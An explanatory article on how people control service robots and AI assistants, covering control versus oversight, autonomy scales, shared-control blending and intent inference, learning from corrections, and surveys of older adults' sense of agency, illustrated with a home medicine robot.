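# Human control of robots and AI assistants that work among people

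## What does it mean to control an AI agent that works among people?

Human control of an AI agent is the capacity to start, direct, limit or stop what the agent does. Engineers have long had that capacity over industrial machines that repeat one movement inside a safety cage. It is harder to keep over a service robot, which does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, because a home, hospital ward or street changes from minute to minute and the people there are busy with other things. Software assistants that book, buy and send messages for someone raise a similar difficulty, since websites and other people's replies change too. Roboticists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all studied the problem, but they use its central terms differently.

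Who controls a home robot can change several times during one ordinary errand, such as fetching prescribed medicine. Imagine an elderly woman who lives alone in a flat and takes tablets twice a day. Her robot drives to the kitchen, opens a cupboard, picks out the right box and brings it to her chair. Her daughter visits at weekends, a carer comes on weekday mornings, and some of the manufacturer's staff can connect to the robot remotely.

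### Agents that depend on their surroundings

The medicine robot is a situated agent, meaning that it senses and acts in a changing environment, so its behaviour depends on what it meets there. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, uses the term for an agent that can behave appropriately for its goals in an environment that constrains what it can sense and do. By his definitions, a robot is a physical situated agent built by people. Software can also be a situated agent if it can sense and alter a changing environment, for instance by placing an order on a website.

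The situated approach to AI began as a protest against the view, held by most AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s, that robots should reason first and move afterwards. Shakey, a wheeled robot at SRI International in California, kept a symbolic description of its rooms, planned a series of steps from it and then carried them out. This method ran into combinatorial explosion, in which the number of cases grows so fast with the number of things in the world that no program can work through them all.

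In 1986 Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a robot that worked largely without an internal model of the world. His "subsumption architecture" consists of layers that all read the sensors at the same time. The lowest layer steers away from objects, the next makes the robot wander, and a third makes it explore. Higher layers can block or replace the signals that pass through lower ones, and there is no central planner. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again has less need to remember what it saw. One robot of this type, Herbert, collected drink cans.

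Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, came to a related view by studying people. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she analysed how people used a photocopier with a built-in help program. The program relied on its designers' plan of how a user would proceed, so when users did something else, its instructions no longer fitted their situation. Suchman argued that a plan is a resource that people consult and depart from as things happen. A canoeist may choose a route through the rapids from the bank, but has to respond to the current once in the water.

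Brooks's robots had little memory and no language, and it was hard to design them to choose sensibly among many competing layers. A medicine robot has to remember the morning dose and understand a spoken request, so it needs stored knowledge as well as quick reactions. Many newer robots use large language models for part of this. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of such robots in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*. They describe adapting to unexpected situations and unpredictable people as a persistent difficulty in the field that language models may ease.

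For control, this history means that nobody can list every situation in advance. As a rough count, suppose that twenty facts about the kitchen matter to the errand and that each is either true or false, such as whether the floor is wet, whether the cat is in the doorway, or whether a second box with a similar label stands on the shelf. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million, and forty such facts can combine in more than a trillion. The designers also do not know all the relevant facts to begin with.

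They can narrow the problem by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from driverless vehicles, where it covers place, weather and traffic. For the medicine robot, the domain might be limited to one floor with the lights on, no stairs, and boxes from one pharmacy. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), a machine that performs well enough without help in very diverse conditions is more autonomous than one that does so only in a tightly controlled place, even if people intervene equally rarely in both.

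People are also part of the robot's surroundings. The woman chose the robot, or someone chose it for her. Her carer, neighbour and grandchild may not have agreed to its presence, but it still has to be safe around them.

### Control and oversight

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" of AI. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that these texts seldom make clear what the phrase means, and distinguish oversight from control. They start from management research, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Control is exercised before or during operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight involves reviewing what happened, or setting policy and governance, in order to detect failures, correct them, or give people reasons to prevent future ones.

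The maker of the robot in the flat controls it before the errand begins, through a program that blocks a second dose within eight hours. A stop button on the robot's back lets someone control it during the errand. The daughter who reads the week's log on Sunday exercises oversight, as does a pharmacist who reviews the records of a hundred such robots.

The line between oversight and control blurs when a person watches live. The daughter might get a phone alert when the robot opens the cupboard for the third time in a morning. She is then overseeing the robot, but she can't prevent anything it does unless she can also halt it. Manheim and Homewood write that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. They also show that the label can depend on where someone draws the system's boundary. In their example, a manager can describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the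 end as a machine with separate oversight, or as one system that includes a person. The carer who checks the tablets before the woman swallows them is in the inspector's position. On their account, either description is acceptable if the firm states what the check is for and how it achieves that.

Their argument implies that a machine can be controlled with no person at hand only if somebody has specified all the relevant systems and situations beforehand. Engineers can do this for a fuel injection pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise anyway. They cannot do it for a kitchen, so a person must be available to exercise judgement while a robot works there. That person needs to understand the robot and have time to act.

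Those conditions can lapse even if nobody changes the machine. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails once the owner uses the car to transport children. A medicine robot has the same weakness if its makers rely on the woman to read the label, because her eyesight may get worse. Controllability, a term that the International Organization for Standardization defines for AI systems, is the degree to which an authorised person or system can observe an agent's state and change it as intended, in time. It therefore depends on both the robot and its circumstances.

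### Forms of control

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. An employee of the firm would watch through the robot's cameras, steer it to the kitchen and close its gripper on the box. This takes a person's attention for the whole task, as *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out, whereas a delivery robot needs orders and supervision only at intervals.

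Shared control combines a person's commands with the robot's own in one movement. For example, a person pushes a joystick towards a cupboard, and the robot adjusts the path to avoid a table leg.

Supervisory control lets the machine do more by itself. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who worked on undersea vehicles in the 1970s, did much to establish the term. A computer on the vehicle decides and acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a distant person monitors it and occasionally gives it new instructions or takes over. In one system from his laboratory, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, store the routine and run it later with one button. The operator could take back control immediately by pulling on the control stick. In the flat, somebody would tell the robot to fetch the morning tablets, follow its progress on a screen and step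 in if it went to the wrong cupboard.

Remote assistance is a lighter form of help, in which a distant person advises a robot that continues to control its own movements. For example, the robot might send a picture of two similar boxes, an employee marks the left one, and the robot works out the reach and the grip. Firms can easily blur the difference between remote assistance and teleoperation when they describe their services. The difference matters a lot if the connection drops, because only an assisted robot can still control its movements without the remote person.

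Control can also pass back and forth between a person and a robot. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) distinguish simultaneous control, where both act at once, from exchanged control, where only one acts at a time. For example, a person exchanges control with a robot vacuum cleaner by carrying it into each room and leaving it to clean. The handover itself can go wrong. The MIT system needed a special takeover state because the operator's control arm and the robot's arm could be in different positions at the moment of handover.

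One machine may offer several of these arrangements. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a robot system in a kitchen that takes commands from eye movements and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user steers the robot by eye and orders each action. At the middle level, the user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there on its own. At the highest level, the user picks a food or drink and the robot does the rest.

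*From Proposal to Execution* (2026) describes such arrangements in a single notation that pairs what the robot does with what the person does at each step. If *a* stands for "bring the blue box", then (Execute *a*, Noop) means the robot acts while the person stays passive, and (Noop, Execute *a*) means the reverse. In (Propose *a*, Respond *a*), the robot suggests the action and the person answers. If the first pair is used at every step, the robot is fully autonomous. In teleoperation, the human selects and executes every action. A proposal refers to an action but changes nothing in the world, so the blue box stays in the cupboard, and the person can still refuse, until somebody executes the action.

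### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in controlling an agent in relation to a loop, the cycle in which the agent senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the agent needs a person's input or approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts without a person approving or watching at the time.

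In the first arrangement, the robot in the flat asks "Shall I bring the evening tablets?" and waits for a yes. In the second, it announces that it is on its way, and the woman can call it back. In the third, it delivers the tablets at eight o'clock whether or not anyone is paying attention. Even then, the robot may be under some control, because the dose limit still applies.

*Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* compares asking for the user's agreement with going ahead unless the user objects. Asking for agreement keeps users aware of the robot and in command of it, but requires more communication. Going ahead unless they object demands less of them, but they may feel that the robot is making decisions for them. It also relies on someone hearing the announcement and reacting quickly enough, which a person asleep in a chair may not do.

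A system can have a "human in the loop" and still involve very little human judgement. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves a decision that the computer has in effect already made, and call the result a veneer of oversight. This is the case if the robot shows the woman a box she cannot identify and she presses yes. It also makes little sense to give a whole robot one label, because she may be in the loop for the choice of medicine, on the loop while the robot crosses the room, and out of the loop for the force of its grip.

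### Scales of autonomy

In most of robotics, autonomy means the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention. The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers might jointly run undersea vehicles that search for and recover objects. The original table filled three pages, and later authors generally use a condensed version, which the table below paraphrases and applies to the medicine robot.

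| Level | What the computer does | The medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Stands idle while the woman fetches the tablets |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every box in the cupboard |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Lists the two boxes due this morning |
| 4 | Suggests one | Suggests the blood pressure tablets |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Fetches them after she says yes |
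| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Waits thirty seconds, then goes |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Fetches them and reports that it has |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Reports only when she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | Reports only what its program selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Delivers on its own schedule and takes no orders |

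At level 5 a human is in the loop. At level 6 she is on the loop, with half a minute to veto the action, and from level 7 she learns of it only afterwards, if at all. Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to describe the design options, not to recommend ever more automation; they thought fully autonomous undersea robots were out of reach at the time. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scheme by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The medicine robot could then have a high level for finding the box and a low one for deciding whether the woman should have it.

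Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) built a scale for service robots based on whether the person, the robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. Its ten levels run from manual work through teleoperation and several mixed arrangements to full autonomy. Two of the mixed levels differ mainly in who notices trouble. In one, the person monitors the robot and intervenes, and in the other, the robot prompts the person for help. This distinction makes the scale more useful for a home than the undersea scale, which doesn't cover a user who is in another room. However, Beer and her colleagues call both levels "shared control", even where the person and robot never contribute to the same movement.

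Kim and colleagues object that such scales place autonomy on a single line. They reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction and found 235 that defined robot autonomy or implied a definition. Of these, 178 defined it as the absence of a human operator. Another 238 papers used the word only as a label. Kim and colleagues think this loose use of the word explains some findings that appear to conflict, such as one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. The first study seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened, and the second by how capable the robot's reasoning was.

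One taxonomy distinguishes six forms of robot autonomy. Operational autonomy is the degree to which the robot runs without the human operator's involvement. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally, and shared autonomy is the degree to which both human and robot are purposefully involved. Non-deterministic autonomy depends on how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified beforehand. The command "go to the cupboard" gives the robot plenty of latitude, unlike "forward one metre, turn left", which gives it none. Cognitive autonomy concerns reasoning and decisions, and physical autonomy concerns movement and energy supply.

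The first two are separate axes, so more activity by the robot need not mean less by the human. On earlier scales, if a person did 90 per cent of the work, the robot did 10. Kim and colleagues give two counterexamples. A robot that wanders at random has no operator and no goal, so neither side contributes much. In a drone swarm, the machines actively pursue goals while an operator is busy directing them, so both contribute a great deal.

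This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often designers achieve a high degree of both in practice. Involvement is also a poor measure of control. A woman who presses yes forty times a day may control almost nothing about her robot. She may control the things that matter even if she hardly ever touches it, provided its dose limit is sound and she can reach the stop button.

Hospitals have a practical reason to give up the single number. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that reports on clinical robots cover four things: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. The last item can involve several people, whereas the undersea scale refers only to "the human".

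### Who can hold control

*Classifying Human-Robot Interaction* (Yanco and Drury, 2004) includes people's roles in its classification: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic or programmer, and bystander. For agents in homes and public places, it also helps to sort the possible controllers by their position, because the same person may supervise an agent at one moment and operate it the next.

The user, here the woman, says what she wants and when. The remote operator may know the robot far better than she does, but sees only what its cameras send and can do nothing without a connection. The maker seldom intervenes in any one flat, but perhaps has the widest control. It sets the dose limit, the top speed and whose orders the robot follows, and it can change the behaviour of every robot it has sold with one software update.

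A bystander such as the visiting grandchild, who has no task to give the robot, needs to understand roughly what it is about to do and to be able to stop it or make it back away if things go badly. Bystanders' reactions may depend on who seems to be in charge. Kim and colleagues report a study in which people were less likely to swerve out of the way of an autonomous robot than of a teleoperated one.

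Some public officials need to control the robot directly, while others mostly oversee it. A paramedic who finds the robot blocking the hallway must be able to control it immediately, without a password. A safety regulator reads incident reports and, if necessary, orders the maker to change the product.

These powers can conflict within a single errand. The woman asks for another tablet, the maker's dose limit blocks the request, and the daughter tells the robot by phone to go ahead. A stop button does not settle whose decision should stand. It also does not meet the philosophers' standard of meaningful human control, which requires that an agent's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands their role. The daughter may not understand her role, since she may not know why the limit exists.

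## How can a person and a robot control the same movement?

A person and a robot can control the same movement through shared control, which engineers developed largely for robot arms because the arms are awkward to steer by hand. An arm's gripper can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but an ordinary joystick covers only two or three of those six motions at once, so someone steering the arm directly has to keep switching the joystick between sets of motions. Machine assistance for operators dates back to at least 1963, when Goertz described manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise.

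*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into three parts: estimating what the person intends, planning a movement, and blending the commands. These steps repeat many times a second. When the person pushes the joystick, the robot updates its guess about the goal, works out the command it would give by itself, combines that command with the person's, and moves the arm. The person sees the result and pushes again.

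### Inferring the goal

Suppose the woman in the flat uses such an arm to pick up a cup. Two cups stand on the table, one to the left and one to the right, and the robot has no reason at first to favour either. It can apply Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each goal *g* after a series of joystick movements ξ:

P(g | ξ) = P(ξ | g) P(g) / Σ P(ξ | g′) P(g′)

Here P(g) is the probability of goal *g* before the movements, P(ξ | g) is the probability that someone who wanted *g* would make the movements ξ, and the sum runs over all possible goals g′. Suppose people who want the left cup push left 80 per cent of the time at this point, and people who want the right cup push left 30 per cent of the time, perhaps to get round a jug. One push to the left raises the probability of the left cup from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second raises it to 0.88.

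The difficult term is P(ξ | g), which requires a model of how people steer. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) assumed that users try, imperfectly, to take a low-cost path to their goal, so a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. If cost means length, the robot looks for the goal for which the user's path so far is the smallest detour. If a gripper started 50 cm from the left cup and will now travel at least 60 cm in total to reach it, its movements so far have added 10 cm to the trip. If the same movements add only 2 cm to the trip to the right cup, the right cup is the better guess.

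On recordings of eight users, this method identified the correct object for much more of each movement than a rule that always chose the nearest one. But when two objects stood in a line, a small swerve made the robot favour the farther one. Some people also moved one joint of the arm at a time, which a model based on short paths does not predict.

Once the robot starts to help, it can also make the error of treating the arm's whole path as evidence of what the user wants. Its own movement towards one cup then raises the probability it assigns to the user wanting that cup. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoided this by updating the probabilities from the joystick inputs alone.

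### Blending the two commands

Once the robot has settled on a goal, its own command can be as simple as "straight towards the cup". Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, brought many kinds of assistance under a single rule for combining the commands:

u = (1 − α)u_human + αu_robot

The arm carries out the command *u*. The arbitration weight α ranges from 0, where the person teleoperates the arm, to 1, where the robot ignores her input. A system that nudges the arm away from obstacles keeps α constant, while one that takes over for the final grasp switches α from 0 to 1.

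Many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. One early measure of confidence was 1 − d/D, where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If *D* is 50 cm, confidence is 0.2 when the object is 40 cm away and 0.8 when it is 10 cm away.

This works badly when the robot is confident and wrong. Count movement to the right as positive. The woman steers left at 0.10 m/s, but the robot has inferred the right-hand cup and steers right at 0.10 m/s. With α = 0.7,

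u = 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.7 × 0.10 = +0.04 m/s

so the arm moves right at 0.04 m/s while she pushes left. The robot has overruled her. At α = 0.5 the arm would stand still, and it goes her way only if α is lower than that. To stop it at α = 0.7, she would have to command 0.23 m/s, which the joystick may not allow. Worse, if the robot measures confidence by the gripper's distance from the cup, every centimetre in the wrong direction makes it more confident.

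*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system that caps α at 0.8 so that the user always has some control. But the arm can still move against the user's input. In the example above, it would move right at 0.06 m/s with α at the cap.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, when blending leaves the arm stuck, the user can give some command that will get it moving again, except in the contrived case where the robot cancels out every command the user could give. The proof does not guarantee that the arm will go where the user wants.

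*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out that a blended action may be worse than either original command. For example, if the user steers to the left of a vase and the robot steers to the right, both commands are sensible, but their average goes straight into the vase. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) observes that choosing α is usually the hard part of blending, because a good value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is.

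The 2012 study measured the effects of this choice. Eight students steered a robot arm towards one of two objects by moving their bodies in front of a tracking system. In a timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never reached full control. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The experimenters also varied whether the robot's guess was right and whether the object was easy or hard to reach.

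Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and they took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot guessed wrong than when it guessed right. The timid mode was faster whenever the robot was wrong. When the object was hard to reach and the robot was right, every user was faster with the aggressive mode. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. This figure is rough because it comes from eight students, but it lets designers base the choice of α on an error rate they can measure.

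On easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, some people preferred the timid mode, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that they were no longer steering.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident gives no help at the start, when the user may need it, and one that commits early may pick the wrong cup. Javdani and colleagues designed a robot that doesn't have to pick. It evaluates each possible action by its expected cost over all the goals:

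Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the current probability of goal *g*. Q_g is the cost of taking action *a* from the arm's current state *x*, given the user's input *u*, and then acting as well as possible for that goal. The underlying problem is a "partially observable Markov decision process", a decision problem in which something relevant, here the user's goal, is hidden. Solving it exactly takes too much computation, so the researchers used hindsight optimization, in which the robot plans as if it will learn the true goal one step later. It therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants.

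A simplified version of the two-cup example shows the difference. Both cups are 40 cm ahead of the gripper, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right, and the cost is the remaining distance. For each cup, the robot adds a velocity towards it of 0.10 m/s multiplied by that cup's probability. If the right-hand cup has a probability of 60 per cent, the sideways velocities almost cancel. The robot adds about 0.09 m/s forwards, which helps with either cup, and less than 0.01 m/s to the right. The method also penalises departures from the user's command, so if the user pushes left at 0.10 m/s, the arm still moves left.

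*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) classes this approach as policy shaping. The robot takes the person's command into account when deciding how to move, and only that decision reaches the motors. This avoids the problems of averaging two commands, but it needs more computation, and users have reported feeling less comfortable with it.

That discomfort appeared in the original experiment. Ten people with experience in robotics used a pair of joysticks to make an arm grasp a canteen, a block and a glass, with blending and with the new method. They worked faster and gave less input with the new method. They knew they were faster, but still tended to prefer blending. Their average rating was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), though with ten people the difference was not statistically significant.

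They also reported feeling more in control with blending. One complained that the new system seemed to have a mind of its own. Some who liked the new method had changed how they steered, letting the arm move mostly on its own and touching the joystick only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot.

### Performance and the sense of agency

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for a person's feeling of controlling their actions and the results. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found that users lose this feeling even when the robot has the right goal from the start.

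Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a seven-jointed arm to a small can of tomato paste. The researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants the value. The arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick, which also set the arm's speed, so the robot's command affected only the direction. After these trials, the participants rated four statements, including one about whether they had felt they were controlling the arm.

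As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and all four ratings fell. Over 120 trials, longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52), but α affected both, so this doesn't show that people enjoy detours. A designer who tunes a robot for efficiency alone will probably weaken the user's feeling of control. In some trials with a high α, however, the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant's rating was still above neutral.

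Collier and colleagues explain the loss with the comparator model from cognitive science, in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they got. They propose that a robot could track part of this mismatch as it moves by measuring the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm takes. In the example of the wrong cup, that angle is 180 degrees.

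In a second experiment, the same people set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of 192 trials, near 1 in 20.3 per cent and at 0 in 4.7 per cent. But the dial started at 0.5, and participants did not touch it during the task in two thirds of the trials, so the many settings near 0.5 may reflect the starting position. Most participants were under 31. The researchers warn that disabled people, for whom engineers build such arms, may experience agency differently, though an earlier study of people with spinal cord injuries also found that they were more satisfied with manual control than with full autonomy.

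### Learning from pushes and takeovers

A blending rule settles one disagreement at a time, and the robot may repeat its mistake a second later. From the mid-2010s, researchers increasingly studied what a robot could learn from a person's corrections.

One form of correction is a push. Robot arms that are safe to touch traditionally treated a push as a disturbance: the arm gave way and then went back to its planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated it as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. Their robot scores a path by its features, such as height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out the path that the person seems to want, compares it with its own, and updates the weights θ:

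θ_new = θ_old + k[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ(ξ_H) holds the feature totals for the person's path, Φ(ξ_R) holds those for the robot's path, and *k* sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the weight on height starts at 0, a downward push lowers the path's height total by 10 units, and *k* is 0.1. The weight becomes −1, so the robot now counts height as a drawback and plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

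Ten people with technical backgrounds pushed a robot arm to correct it in three tasks, in which it tilted a cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. With the learning robot, they spent less time and effort on pushing, and the arm came closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, they gave the learning robot an average of 5.10 for how well it understood them, compared with 1.70 for the traditional arm. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, rating it 4.70 compared with 4.90 for the traditional arm. The experimenters had chosen both the correct path and the features that mattered, whereas in a kitchen a downward push might mean "lower", "slower" or "avoid that object".

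A takeover is a stronger correction, and robots can learn from it through imitation learning, in which they copy human demonstrations. When a robot copies only good demonstrations, a small error tends to take it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger one. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by collecting an expert's actions in the situations that the learner gets into. The original version switches control between the expert and the learner at random.

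Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this switching makes the expert's demonstrations worse for training. People who sense that a machine is altering their commands tend to overcorrect, as pilots can when they try to steady an aircraft. In their "human-gated" version, the expert takes over when the robot gets into trouble, has sole control until the robot is safe, and then hands control back. The robot learns only from these recoveries. In the blending rule, α is either 0 or 1, and the expert decides which.

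The researchers tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles. The expert took over by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button. Each learner started with 10,000 recorded actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated learner improved faster and more steadily than learners trained by DAgger or by plain copying, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. The method depends on an expert who can spot danger and react quickly, and the researchers advise against using it without one.

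### Humanoids and operators' data

A remote person cannot realistically control everything a walking humanoid does. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, explain that a communication delay that only interrupts a wheeled robot can make a humanoid lose its balance and fall. The fast control therefore has to run on the robot. Helix, a control system for humanoids, combines slow reasoning with a layer that turns camera images into movements 200 times a second, and it controls the joints at least a thousand times a second.

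Humanoid teleoperation usually involves some shared control, even when it isn't called that. The operator might move a pair of hand controllers to show where the robot's hands should go, while the robot adjusts its legs and trunk to stay upright. Newer systems share control of the upper body too. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system in which a person moves the arm while the robot's own policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, controls the fingers. In a 2026 system, the robot adds the person's wrist commands to those of its policy.

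Companies now also employ operators to produce training data, which influences how other robots will move later. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) features Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day controlling a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. One humanoid dataset contains 30 recordings a second from cameras, touch sensors and joints. At that rate, eight hours would yield 864,000 recorded moments.

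Smith and colleagues asked whether such operators should take over completely when they correct a robot, as in the human-gated method, or share control with it. In their system, the robot's share falls when the person's command points in a different direction from the robot's, when the person pushes harder, or when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. In the wrong-cup example, a full push to the left would cut the robot's share, α, from 0.7 to about 0.35 in one step, and the arm would already be moving left at 0.03 m/s.

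Two of the researchers corrected robot arms over five rounds with each method. The arms then worked alone, with these success rates:

| Task | Shared corrections | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real arm) | 70% | 40% |
| Scooping almonds into a bag (real arm) | 50% | 15% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 12% | 5% |
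| Moving an object to a cabinet (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

The rates for the real arms come from only 20 attempts each, but shared corrections did better after every round on both tasks. This is evidence against the view that robots learn best when the human has sole control, at least for arms. Sharing control also made the changes between robot and human control 57 per cent smoother and kept the corrected movements closer to those the robot had already learned.

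The exact rule for α affected learning less than it affected people's control of the arm. In the simulated coffee task, a constant α of 0.5 also led to better learning than full takeovers. But people then typically needed 1.15 seconds to get the arm to follow their commands closely, which is slow if the arm is moving toward someone's face. They needed 0.20 seconds under the adaptive rule and 0.15 seconds with a full takeover.

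Fourteen novices also tried both methods on the real arms. They finished tasks faster with shared control but did not rate it as smoother or less demanding. Their corrections were less useful for training the robots than the researchers' corrections. On the almond task, training on the novices' full takeovers reduced the robot's rate of complete success to zero.

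## How much autonomy do people want from a robot in their home or care?

People who share the steering of a robot arm often accept slower work in return for feeling in control. The owner of a robot that does chores has more options, and may not want to steer it at all. She could drive it herself, teach it a routine and leave it alone, let a company's employee drive it over the internet, or rely on the software it came with. Most people's preferred level of autonomy seems to depend on the chore and, at least as much, on who or what would control the robot in their place.

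### What a resident gains from each

The simplest argument for autonomy is that it spares people the work of steering the robot. A robot that brings in the mail saves its owner little effort if she has to watch through its camera all the way to the letterbox and back. The people who would gain most from a robot are often the least able to drive one, for instance because of a severe tremor or drowsiness after an operation. For them, "user control" may in practice mean control by a relative or carer.

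Autonomy can also protect people's privacy at home. Rueben and Smart (2016), writing when home robots were still rare, pointed out that a remote operator can drive a robot around someone's home and handle the things in it. A robot that does the whole job by itself needs no operator, but this protects privacy only if its recordings also stay in the home.

One reason to give people control over a household robot is that many household decisions depend on the owner's preference, such as which cardigan to bring or whether the newspaper on the floor is rubbish. A robot can carry out these tasks competently and still not do what its owner wanted. An owner who can see what the robot is doing and take over can also prevent plain errors, such as putting a wool jumper in a hot wash.

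Autonomy is also a matter of dignity. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, cite research that links a stronger sense of control to better physical health and well-being in older adults. They worry that a robot that takes over everyday decisions could leave its owner worse off over time, even if it does the housework well. This is an inference, since the health research was not about robots. They also borrow the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for a robot that acts for a user's supposed benefit when the user may not know its objective or agree with it.

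In earlier surveys, older adults welcomed robots for chores, managing information and moving objects, but not for every household task. In research on a mobile robot that a caregiver operated remotely, users preferred more autonomy for simple tasks and less for complex ones. Yang and colleagues suspected that risk matters more than complexity. For example, sorting medicine bottles is simple, but a mistake can put someone in hospital.

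### A survey of four robots

Their survey also covered robots driven by a stranger, which earlier comparisons had left out. They recruited 21 people at an American university, showed them a 90-second video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and then described four versions of it. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores without an order if it detected a need. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations and then did them alone. A professional operator drove the third remotely and could log in whenever the robot was on. The user drove the fourth, from any distance.

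For each version, participants rated six statements about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility from 1 to 5, and the average was their sense of agency. The researchers fitted a statistical model with two main yes-or-no features: whether the robot acts autonomously, and whether a third party (the operator or the manufacturer) runs or programs it. Each coefficient is the number of points a feature adds to or subtracts from the rating.

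Autonomous action had a coefficient of −0.865 and third-party involvement one of −1.996. The model also has an interaction term of +0.980, which applies only when both features are present. Starting from 3.365, the rating for a robot with neither feature, the four predictions come out as follows:

| Robot | Sum | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user drives it | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it works alone | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
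| An operator drives it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| It works alone on the manufacturer's program | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |

Without the interaction term, the fully autonomous robot's predicted rating would be 0.5, which is below the bottom of the scale. Autonomy and third-party control both take decisions away from the user, so adding the two penalties counts some of the same loss twice, and the +0.980 corrects for that. Once someone else is in charge, making the robot autonomous changes the predicted rating by only +0.115 (−0.865 + 0.980). Participants' actual ratings of the operator's robot and the fully autonomous one did not differ significantly.

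Yang and colleagues conclude that third-party involvement harms the sense of agency much more than autonomy does. Their results support this most clearly for the remote operator. The user's sense of agency falls by about two points when a remote operator replaces her at the controls. When the robot works alone, it is about one point lower with the manufacturer's program than with the user's (−1.996 + 0.980 = −1.016). That is not much more than the 0.865 points she loses by letting a robot act on her own program instead of controlling it herself.

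The researchers stress the good rating for the robot that the user teaches, an approach they call end-user programming. They take the rating as evidence that a robot can act autonomously without its owner losing control. However, participants read that they could take over this robot with a controller if they disliked what it did, and the description of the fully autonomous robot did not include this option. Some of the difference between 2.5 and 1.5 may therefore come from the controller rather than the teaching.

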